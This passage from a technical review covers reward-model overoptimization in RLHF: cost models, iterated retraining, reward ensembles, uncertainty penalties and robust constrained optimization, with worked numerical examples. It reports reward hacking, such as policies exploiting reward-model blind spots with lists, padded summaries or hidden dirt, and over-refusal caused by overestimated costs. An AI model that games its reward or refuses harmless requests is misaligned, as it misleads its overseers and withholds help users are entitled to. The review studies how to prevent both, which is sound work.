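with each term added up over an episode and the sensor reward counted as the increase from the start. The equation holds because every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's possession. For the new agent the totals were 3 = 2 + 1. The paper describes its behaviour as free of abandoned dirt, but by its own accounting the remaining unit of cost must be a piece that the robot picked up and never delivered.

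The equation requires a cost that detects every exploit. If the learned cost missed some kinds of covering, a piece of dirt hidden in those ways would earn one point without a penalty, as much as a delivered piece, for less work. Training would then favour the kinds of covering that the cost model fails to recognize. If the cost model instead mistook deliveries for covering, each delivery would earn 1 − 2 = −1, and the robot would do better to leave the dirt alone, an error that resembles over-refusal.

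For language models, *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a learned reward into a clean part and a part that reflects exploits, then using an adaptive multiplier to keep the average of the exploit part below a ceiling. The ceiling does not restrict exploits that the learned exploit part fails to capture.

### Retraining over several rounds

Developers can look for missed exploits by collecting labels on the policy's latest responses and retraining the scoring model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a single reward. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller reward models, and a 410-million-parameter policy.

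The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. With retrained reward models and a fresh start from the reference policy, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

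Retraining worked best when the reward model learned from the comparisons of all rounds, not just the latest. Policies did best when they restarted from the reference policy each round. Those that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k. Later rounds would add less, because log k grows by 0.69 from one round to two but by 0.29 from three to four. But the prediction assumes that each round builds on the distance already covered, which is the approach that failed for Wolf and colleagues.

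Safe RLHF also builds each round on the previous policy, but its developers tried to avoid overoptimized checkpoints. Wolf and colleagues instead ran a fixed 6,000 steps per round with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. Their result suggests that continuing from an overoptimized policy is risky, but it does not show that Safe RLHF's rounds failed.

With a separate cost model, fresh labels are likely to correct underestimated costs better than overestimated ones. If the policy exploits an underestimated cost, its new responses include the harmful answers, and workers can label them. But if an overestimated cost has made the policy refuse a harmless question, its new responses are mostly refusals, and correct labels on those provide no evidence that a direct answer would have been harmless.

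Keeping earlier comparisons helps if they include such answers. Developers can also add them on purpose. *Safety for Whom?* added training examples with harmless prompts that look dangerous, and refusals of such prompts in a separate test fell from 33% to 4%. Refusals of prompts the model should refuse also fell, from 92% to 88%.

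## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties on one reward model

New labels correct a reward model's errors only after a policy has found them. Developers can also try to estimate beforehand where the model is unreliable and lower its scores there. Researchers have mostly tested this on a single reward with no learned cost, which is the same as setting λ to zero.

### How to train and combine an ensemble

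The usual estimate of reliability comes from an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained network, using the same comparisons and settings. Only the random seed differed, so each model started with a different output layer and saw the data in a different order. They trained every model on all the data because models trained on less performed worse.

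Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so the models need a common zero point before their scores can be combined. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) creates one with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the scores into one reward. They took the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus k times the variance. Suppose five models score two responses to the same prompt, and k is 0.5:

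| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The mean prefers B because four models score it highly. The other two rules prefer A because the fifth model disagrees about B. (The variances here divide by four, one less than the number of models. Coste and colleagues divide by five, which gives B a score of 1.0 and still leaves A ahead.)

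If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 1, a policy trained on the mean gives B 2.7 times as often as A. A policy trained with the variance penalty gives A about 4.5 times as often as B, and one trained on the minimum gives A about 18 times as often as B.

If the four models are right and B is truly worth 4, both cautious rules make the policy worse, because disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is wrong.

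### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula. It replaces a response's single score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. For an ensemble of five, p gives each model's score a probability of 1/5.

They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a price of β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

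minimum over Q of [average r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)]

To find it, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C. Substituting these into the expression in brackets turns it into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C

The first term is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The minimum is therefore

effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. For response B at β = 1, Q* puts 97% of the probability on the fifth model's score of −1, and the effective reward is 0.58.

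When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, changing p costs almost nothing, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the effective reward approaches the minimum. In between, the formula expands into the mean μ, minus σ²/(2β), plus terms that depend on the skew and the tails of the distribution. For a Gaussian distribution these further terms are zero, which leaves

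effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with k = 1/(2β). The example used this value of k, since β was 1. Here are the results for response B at other values of β:

| β | Exact effective reward of B | Gaussian form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −22 |

Response A stays at about 2.0 throughout, so B ranks above A at β = 10 and below it at the two smaller values. At β = 0.1, the Gaussian form gives B a reward far below the lowest of its five scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the Gaussian form for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of skew and tails.

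A handful of scores doesn't determine the variance well either. For Gaussian scores from K models, the relative error of the estimated variance is

√(2/(K − 1))

The typical error is about 71% with five models, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. A penalty of 2.5 points, like the one on response B, would typically be off by about 1.8 points. The formula also multiplies the error by k, which is large when β is small. Safe RLHF used β = 0.1, which would make k equal to 5.

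The value k = 1/(2β) also depends on setting the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the KL coefficient β. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity, and they say that the two have different roles and need not match. One run by Coste and colleagues combined k = 0.1 with β = 0.01, where the formula gives k = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a hand-tuned k may make up for poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which value trains the better policy.

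It is even debatable whether uncertainty should lower a response's reward. Hahami and colleagues start from Bayesian inference instead of an adversary and get β · log E[exp(r/β)], which *raises* the reward of uncertain responses. Response B would then score 3.78 at β = 1. And if p described the developer's uncertainty correctly, the mean would be the right score for anyone who wants the highest average true reward, because that average depends on p only through its mean. The case for pessimism therefore rests on a special aversion to bad outcomes or on doubts about p itself, which are well founded with ensembles.

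### Early results with five reward models

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. They trained the reward models on responses to about 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

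The team first left the policy unchanged and picked the response with the highest learned reward out of up to 12,500. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble minimum or the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to either method prevented it with almost no loss in gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

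When the labels were noisy, the variance across the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training if the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. So training on the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed, and the penalty mostly stopped this.

Four or five models worked better than three, and most reasonable values of k gave similar results. The gains persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. The method requires every reward model to score every response during training, so five models take roughly five times the memory and computation of one.

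### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 1 and an independent part with variance 1. Averaging five models reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and no number of models can reduce it below 1. With five models, learned reward exceeds true reward by 1.2/β instead of 2/β in the Gaussian illustration with a single reward. The variance among the models measures only the independent part. If this variance is the same for every response, subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the policy, which depends only on differences between scores.

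Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied models share fewer errors. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

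On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the accuracy of the largest models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the top score to the same one only 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 26% if they came from different runs.

Comparing reward models from the same pretraining run hides much of their overestimation. The largest models gave the summaries they chose an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those summaries at 2.63, and models from other runs scored them at 2.35. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore exposed less than half as much overestimation as changing the pretraining seed.

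The quality of the chosen responses followed the same pattern. The table gives the share of prompts on which a response chosen with the 3-billion-parameter models beat one from the unoptimized policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward used to choose | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
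| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Here the plain mean did best, but Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules did better when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that caution helped slightly, and only with smaller reward models on summaries. Caution may help most when the individual models are poor.

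Ensembles did not stop overoptimization under PPO. With the smallest reward models on the summary task, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger reward model's score for the policy from −0.40 to −1.78 when the policy was trained on a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when it was trained on the mean of five with different pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons, so its scores may understate the overoptimization. Judgments from a separate language model, prompted to pick the better response, showed more overoptimization than those scores did.

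Eisenstein and colleagues then found five patterns in the trained policies' outputs that all the reward models encouraged. In dialogue, about half the answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward measured whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with the article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

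A variance penalty can't discourage any of these habits, because the models all give them similarly high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Separate pretraining runs reduce the problem, but each run takes as much compute as building a new base model. Even these runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text.

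### Later tests of ensembles

Both of these studies date from 2023, and their largest reward models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of four reward models with a newer 8-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Policies trained on the ensemble's minimum reward or with a variance penalty still overoptimized.

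*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also tests an ensemble in its language-model experiment, where the learned reward came from a 70-million-parameter model and the true reward from an 8-billion-parameter one. The ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. It did worse than the paper's own method on worst-case reward, but that method maximizes worst-case reward.

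These results are closer to the conclusions of Eisenstein and colleagues than to the more hopeful ones of Coste and colleagues. But the reward models are small by current standards, and a gap of this size between the learned and the gold model may make shared errors unusually common.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Much of the memory and compute an ensemble needs goes to storing and running several complete networks. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used one network with three output heads and trained the policy on the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this method reached about the same gold score as three separate networks and needed one pass over the comparisons instead of three.

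That result shows that three heads can replace three networks that differ only in their seeds, but not that the heads can detect shared errors. They are poorly suited to this because they all use the same features. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to their error. They suggest that the relation depends on the task, but their own calibration test is inconclusive.

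A compromise is to use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which gives each ensemble member its own small set of trainable weights inside a shared, frozen network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. LoRA ensembles use little memory, but each member still has to process every response.

It is also possible to estimate uncertainty without any ensemble. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of d features, e, by a list of learned weights. As in Latham and Moharrami's bound, a score is uncertain if it depends on features that the training data hardly cover. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turn this into a formula:

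u = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The matrix M is the sum of eeᵀ over all training responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b depends on the data and the required confidence. For example, suppose 10,000 training responses have two unrelated features, with typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. The uncertainty of a new response is about 0.01b if it has only the first feature, at size 1, and about 0.1b if it has only the second, at the same size.

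Developers can compute M⁻¹ once, before policy training starts. Each response then needs one pass through the reward model and about d² multiplications, which add very little computation to that pass. Bayesian last layers take about as much computation. They put a probability distribution on that layer's weights, which gives each score a Gaussian distribution, so the formula μ − σ²/(2β) applies without truncation.

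Zhang and colleagues compared their estimate with ensembles of three models, using a 13-billion-parameter model to supply the gold reward. Their estimate for a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose with the gap between learned and gold reward about as reliably as disagreement among three models of that size did. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap much less well, and on the summary task the two were negatively correlated.

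The formula bounds the true error only under strong assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, and only up to a constant that Zhang and colleagues drop. It also takes the features as given, so if the network represents a harmful answer the same way as thousands of harmless ones in the training data, u is small however wrong the score is. Biased labels don't increase u either, because M depends on which responses people compared, not on which they chose.

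### When pessimism helps and when it goes too far

A simple bound shows why lowering uncertain scores can help. Suppose the true reward of every response lies within u of its learned score r̂, where u can differ between responses. The lowered score r̂ − u is then never above the true reward or more than 2u below it. A policy that maximizes the average of r̂ − u, with the usual KL penalty, can therefore fall short of any other policy by at most twice the average of u over *that other policy's* responses.

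Without the deduction, the bound also includes the average of u over the trained policy's own responses, and training tends to favor responses with high u. Suppose u is 0.1 for the familiar answers a good policy would give and 5 for strange ones. The shortfall is then at most 0.2 points with the deduction, however many strange answers exist, but could reach 5.1 points without it. The guarantee fails if the true reward differs from the score by more than u, which can happen when all the models in an ensemble share an error.

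Deducting u from every response separately can be more cautious than the uncertainty justifies. Suppose one response has an unusual feature and another has its exact opposite. If the weight on that feature is too high, the model overestimates one response and underestimates the other. Deducting u from each guards against overestimating both, which an error in that weight cannot cause.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this with adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). It looks for the single set of last-layer weights, within the range the data allow, that gives the whole policy the lowest average reward. The deduction then depends on the features averaged over all the policy's responses, so opposite features cancel. The length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors, so this deduction is never larger than the average of the separate deductions. In the example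 with two responses, it is zero if the policy gives both equally often.

AdvPO also measures the reward relative to acceptable reference answers, such as good ones written by people, so uncertainty that affects the policy's responses and the reference answers equally has no effect.

The team trained policies on human comparisons and judged them with a combination of GPT-4 and human raters. On summaries, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. It won 55% and lost 39% against a version of PPO that also used the reference answers, so a good part of its advantage came from those answers. It won 60% and lost 33% against an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models with a variance penalty, although it needed only one such model. The differences were smaller on a dialogue dataset, where the reference answers varied in quality.

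### Keeping to responses the data support

Uncertainty penalties lower the scores of unusual responses by varying amounts. Dai, Chen and colleagues instead set a boundary around the responses the reward model can score reliably, and leave the scores inside it unchanged. To find the boundary, they also train the reward model to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is zero. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice the method needs a cutoff above zero.

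A check on responses generated during training supported the idea. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the new response contained only supported tokens, but on 58.10% when it contained an unsupported token, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) trains this network to predict the lowest possible value after any unsupported token. Dai, Chen and colleagues prove that, if every update is exact, the policy keeps improving until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. For such policies, BSPO does not change the predicted value of any supported token.

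In their experiments, the gold score kept rising under BSPO with all three sizes of reward model, even at KL divergences where ordinary KL penalties had failed. Moskovitz and colleagues' method, which holds the learned score at a threshold, kept that score steady in this test, but the gold score continued to change. BSPO adds almost no computation to PPO, because the reward model makes both predictions in one pass.

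BSPO is weak against errors inside the boundary. About 8% of the dialogue answers that Eisenstein and colleagues examined were lists, so the tokens that begin a list would probably count as supported, and BSPO would do little to stop a policy from turning half its answers into lists. The boundary also excludes good answers of a kind the annotators never saw. Dai, Chen and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer. They used a gold model for the main tests because human ratings would have cost too much.

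### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes only that the true reward has a known correlation φ with the learned reward across the reference policy's behaviour. It trains the policy to perform as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this assumption, and needs no ensemble or boundary.

To see what this involves, rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Every possible true reward then has the form

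φ · r̂ + √(1 − φ²) · z

where z is uncorrelated with r̂ and also has a standard deviation of 1. The worst z is low wherever training has raised the probability of a response by more than a straight-line relation with r̂ would predict. With m as the average learned reward under the trained policy, the lowest possible average of the true reward is

φm − √(1 − φ²) · √(χ² − m²)

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. Like the KL divergence, it measures how far the policy has moved, but it grows much faster when a rare response becomes common.

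The guarantee weakens quickly as training proceeds. Suppose φ is 0.7, the learned reward is Gaussian, and training reaches the best policy for some β, with each whole response counted as one action. Then χ² = exp(m²) − 1, and the formula gives:

| Rise in learned reward (m) | KL divergence | Lowest possible change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.22 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 2 | −3.63 |

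At a KL divergence of 2, the true reward could have fallen by more than three standard deviations. PPO usually moves a policy much further than that, and Coste and colleagues plotted KL divergences of up to 150. For language models, the formula is therefore more useful as a training penalty than as a guarantee.

The paper tests the method in the language-model experiment and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and tomato watering. The method had the highest worst-case reward, and its true reward was competitive with that of an earlier method that penalizes χ² alone. In a variant for rewards built from known features, the worst case also shows which features the policy is most exposed to. This variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features it left out.

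The method doesn't rely on disagreement between ensemble members, so errors they all share don't undermine it. But it cannot limit errors on responses the reference policy never gives. Estimating χ² also requires another network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and when that network was trained too briefly, policies drifted into unfamiliar behaviour. To choose φ, the paper trains a policy for each of several values and keeps the value that gives the best worst-case reward (φ = 0.4 for the language model). If the true correlation is lower than the chosen φ, the real worst case is worse than the formula allows.

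## Penalizing uncertainty in both models at once

An uncertainty penalty on a reward model lowers a response's estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. The combined score r̂ − λĉ subtracts the cost, so being cautious about harm means raising the estimated cost when it is uncertain.

### Opposite directions for reward and cost

Suppose five cost models score a response −2, −2, −2, −2 and 3. The mean is −1, but the fifth score suggests serious harm. A developer who copied the minimum rule that Coste and colleagues use for rewards would set the cost to −2 and ignore the fifth score. Copying their variance penalty would be worse, because with k = 0.5, the mean minus k times the variance is −3.5, which is below all five scores. The policy would then gain by finding responses on which the cost models disagree. For costs, the cautious versions of these rules are the maximum, which is 3,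 and the mean plus k times the variance, which is 1.5.

The right direction depends on what the score measures. Llama 2's safety model gives higher scores to safer responses, so taking the minimum is the cautious choice.

Some exploration methods deliberately use optimistic estimates of reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes LAMBDA, a method for simulated robots that samples several learned models of the environment and uses the highest estimates of both reward and cost. The high reward estimate encourages the robot to try promising behaviour, and the high cost estimate keeps it away from hazards. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate exploration policy that uses a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. In both methods the agent then observes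 the actual outcomes, which corrects overly optimistic estimates. In RLHF nothing corrects the scores until the next round of labelling, so optimism about reward would only add to the overestimates that training already exploits.

### Separate penalties and a joint penalty

A developer can penalize each model for its own uncertainty and then combine the results, or combine the scores first and penalize the variance of the combination. In this section, σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations of the reward and cost scores across ensemble members for one response, and ρ is the correlation between reward and cost scores across pairs of members. For example, a response might have a mean reward of 3 and a mean cost of 0.2, with σ_r = 0.6, σ_c = 0.5, λ = 2 and β = 0.5.

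With the weight from Hahami and colleagues, k = 1/(2β) = 1, separate penalties give

(3 − 0.6²) − 2 × (0.2 + 0.5²) = 1.74

The joint penalty is k times the variance of the difference:

3 − 2 × 0.2 − (σ_r² + λ²σ_c² − 2λρσ_rσ_c)

| Rule | Deduction | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 2.60 |
| Separate penalties | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| Joint penalty, ρ = 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.84 |
| Joint penalty, ρ = 0 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
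| Joint penalty, ρ = −0.5 | 1.96 | 0.64 |

The separate rule ignores ρ and multiplies the cost variance by λ, while the joint rule multiplies it by λ². The imaginary adversary of Hahami and colleagues explains the different multipliers. Under the joint rule, the adversary incurs a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence, whichever score it distorts. Under the separate rule, the penalty for distorting the cost is also β, but the developer then multiplies the whole result by λ, so the effective penalty is λβ. At λ = 2, the penalty is twice as large as under the joint rule and the adversary does half the damage. If λ is below 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the separate rule is stricter.

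The joint rule doesn't depend on the units of cost. If a developer doubles every cost and halves λ, the combined score and the joint penalty stay the same. The separate rule's deduction for cost doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, because variance grows with the square of the scale.

Taking the worst reward and the worst cost separately never gives a higher score than taking the worst combined score across pairs of models. Suppose three reward models score a response 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6, three cost models score it −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and the combined score is reward minus twice the cost. The lowest reward and the highest cost give 2.4 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.0. If the models are paired in the order listed, the combined scores are 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, so the worst is 2.2. The worst would be 1.0 only if the lowest reward and the highest cost belonged to the same pair. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022)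 makes the same point about control tasks, where the environment that is worst for reward need not be the one that is worst for cost.

### The multiplier needs its own penalty

A joint penalty is appropriate for the score that the policy maximizes, but λ is adjusted according to average cost, where errors in the reward can't offset errors in the cost. Raising the correlation between the two errors from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 reduces the joint penalty without making the cost any less uncertain.

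Choosing λ to minimize the jointly penalized Lagrangian causes another problem. Its slope implies that training should compare τ with the average of

ĉ + 2k(λσ_c² − ρσ_rσ_c)

This quantity contains λ, so raising λ can push it further above the threshold. With k = 1/(2β), each extra unit of λ directly adds the average of σ_c²/β. The resulting change in the policy lowers the quantity by only about its variance among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. If the average σ_c² exceeds that variance, λ keeps growing. A simpler arrangement uses the joint penalty in the policy's score and a cost-only penalty in the average used to update λ.

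That cost-only penalty can be smaller than the sum of the penalties on individual responses. If one cost model scores two responses 1 and −1 and another scores them −1 and 1, both models give an average of 0, but taking the highest score for each response gives an average of 1. As and colleagues avoid this excess by estimating the policy's total cost under each sampled model and taking the largest total.

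### Why reward and cost models have to form pairs

Ordinary ensembles cannot be used to estimate ρ. If five reward models and five cost models differ only in their independent random seeds, reward model 1 is no more closely related to cost model 1 than to cost model 4. Any correlation between the two lists of scores is due to chance, even if a gap in the data has caused errors in all ten models.

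Pairing a reward model with a cost model is only meaningful if the two share a source of error that varies from pair to pair. One way to arrange this is to draw a random sample of the labelled comparisons, with replacement, train both models on it, and draw a new sample for the next pair. If a sample contains few long medical answers, both models trained on it are likely to misjudge such answers. Safe RLHF's data suit this method because workers judged helpfulness and harm on the same responses. Latham and Moharrami assume the same kind of data and note that using the dependence between the two labels would require an explicit joint model, for which paired ensembles are an informal substitute. Each pair could also have its own pretraining run, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed exposed more errors than changing the fine-tuning seed.

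The developer can compute r̂ − λĉ for each pair and take the variance or the minimum of the results, without having to calculate ρ.

Five pairs give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate is typically off by 0.5, which in the example moves the penalized score from 1.24 to 0.64 or 1.84. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 100 pairs. Resampling also weakens the individual models, because a sample as large as the original dataset contains only about 63% of the dataset's distinct comparisons.

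### Equal penalties and penalties that vary

Adding the same penalty m to every response's estimated cost has the same effect as using a cost model that overstates every cost by m. The penalty subtracts λm from every combined score, so it changes no ranking while λ is fixed. But λ then rises until the average of ĉ is m below the threshold τ. The penalty is therefore only a safety margin, like Latham and Moharrami's tightened limit, and a developer could get the same result without an ensemble by lowering τ by m. A penalty that varies between prompts, but not among the responses to each prompt, works the same way.

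The penalty can change which responses win only if it varies among the responses to one prompt. The example of the locked front door shows how much the result depends on which responses are penalized. The table shows what happens when 1.5 points are added to some or all of the learned costs, which are otherwise correct, and λ settles again with a threshold of zero.

| Responses penalized | λ | Guide to picking any lock | Advice for a resident | Refusal | True average cost |
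|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 38% | 56% | 7% | 0.0 |
| All three | 1.37 | 5% | 63% | 32% | −1.5 |
| Only the guide | 0.56 | 25% | 68% | 7% | −0.4 |
| Only the advice | 0.94 | 37% | 33% | 30% | −0.5 |

Penalizing the guide makes it rarer without adding refusals. Penalizing the advice hardly affects the guide but more than quadruples refusals, because the advice no longer offsets the guide's cost. The two penalties each lower the average cost by about the same amount. A varying penalty is therefore better than a uniform margin only if the uncertain responses tend to be the harmful ones.

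### More refusals and lost feasibility

Refusals are similar across prompts, so different cost models will usually score them similarly. Their scores are more likely to differ for direct answers on topics with few harm labels. Penalizing this disagreement therefore tends to favour refusals on the topics that annotators covered least.

In the earlier example of a question about killing a frozen computer process, the correct answer and the refusal had the same true cost, so the answer leads by its three extra points of reward at any λ. If the models agree about the refusal, then at λ = 2 and k = 1 a separate cost penalty puts the refusal ahead when σ_c for the answer exceeds 1.22. The joint penalty does so when σ_c exceeds 0.87, if the reward is certain. At β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, k is 5 and the thresholds fall to 0.55 and 0.39.

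Taking the highest cost has a similar effect. If each of five cost models gives a harmless answer a positive cost 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one does so 23% of the time. Pandit and colleagues give two examples of safe answers that the Safe RLHF cost model classified as unsafe, with costs of 0.80 and 0.70. Their own model classified both as safe. An ensemble that included both models and took the highest cost would repeat the false alarms.

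A penalty can also make the limit impossible to meet. In Chittepu and colleagues' test with Llama-3.2-3B, at a threshold of −4.25, a uniform penalty of 0.25 points (σ_c = 0.5, k = 1) would have raised λ about tenfold. With k = 5, the penalty would be 1.25 points, and no policy would meet the limit.

### What language-model experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with ensembles or model-uncertainty penalties applied to both the reward model and the cost model, or to the cost model alone, though several projects come close.

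In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that output a range instead of a single score. One of their three datasets was the Safe RLHF team's preference data. Their method gives responses with wide ranges less influence on GRPO updates. In their example, a padded answer to a request for a brief tip gets an unreliable reward of 20, while a good answer gets 8. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO pushes the policy away from the good answer. The method has one reward and no separate cost. It would also be a poor way to make a cost more cautious, because giving uncertain responses less influence would weaken the push away from a response that looks harmful.

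*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the cost according to how much a single cost model's scores vary from response to response. That variation helps measure sampling uncertainty but does not indicate whether the scores are right.

*RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty estimates without training policies on them and names safety-constrained alignment as a future application. Tulane University's project plan, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding*, includes estimating the uncertainty of both rewards and costs and using it when a model generates text, but reports no results for that part.

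### Caution about reward, cost or both in control tasks

Experiments with simulated robots offer more direct comparisons. In these experiments, the uncertainty is about how the environment responds to an action, such as how a pole swings if it is heavier than expected. A common goal, as in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that satisfy each constraint in that constraint's own worst case.

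Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained agents with three altered versions of each simulator and tested them on nine or ten others. The cautious agents used the lowest predicted reward, the highest predicted cost or both, and those that used the highest cost also used it to adjust λ. The table shows averages over six tasks and five training runs for two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

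| Caution about | Reward, D4PG | Cost above limit, D4PG | Reward, DMPO | Cost above limit, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Caution about cost reduced violations by more than a third, while caution about reward hardly reduced them. Using both gave the best averages, but the differences in reward are uncertain because the reported spreads were 57 to 93 points. In one task, the cautious agents ended far below the cost limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign of excessive caution.

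*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) tests caution about reward and cost together. One set of agents prepared for the environment with the lowest reward, another for the one with the highest cost, and a third for the one with the lowest combined score. Another version learned the worst combined case gradually. Results are reported as reward minus 500 for each point of cost above the limit.

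| Task | No caution | Reward | Cost | Combined score | Combined score, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing an inventory | −3,977 | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 | −3,059 |
| Grid 1, unreliable moves | −134 | −4,826 | −200 | −191 | −77 |
| Grid 1, altered moves | −124 | −4,751 | −735 | −274 | −72 |
| Grid 2, unreliable moves | −259 | −276 | −31 | −317 | −48 |
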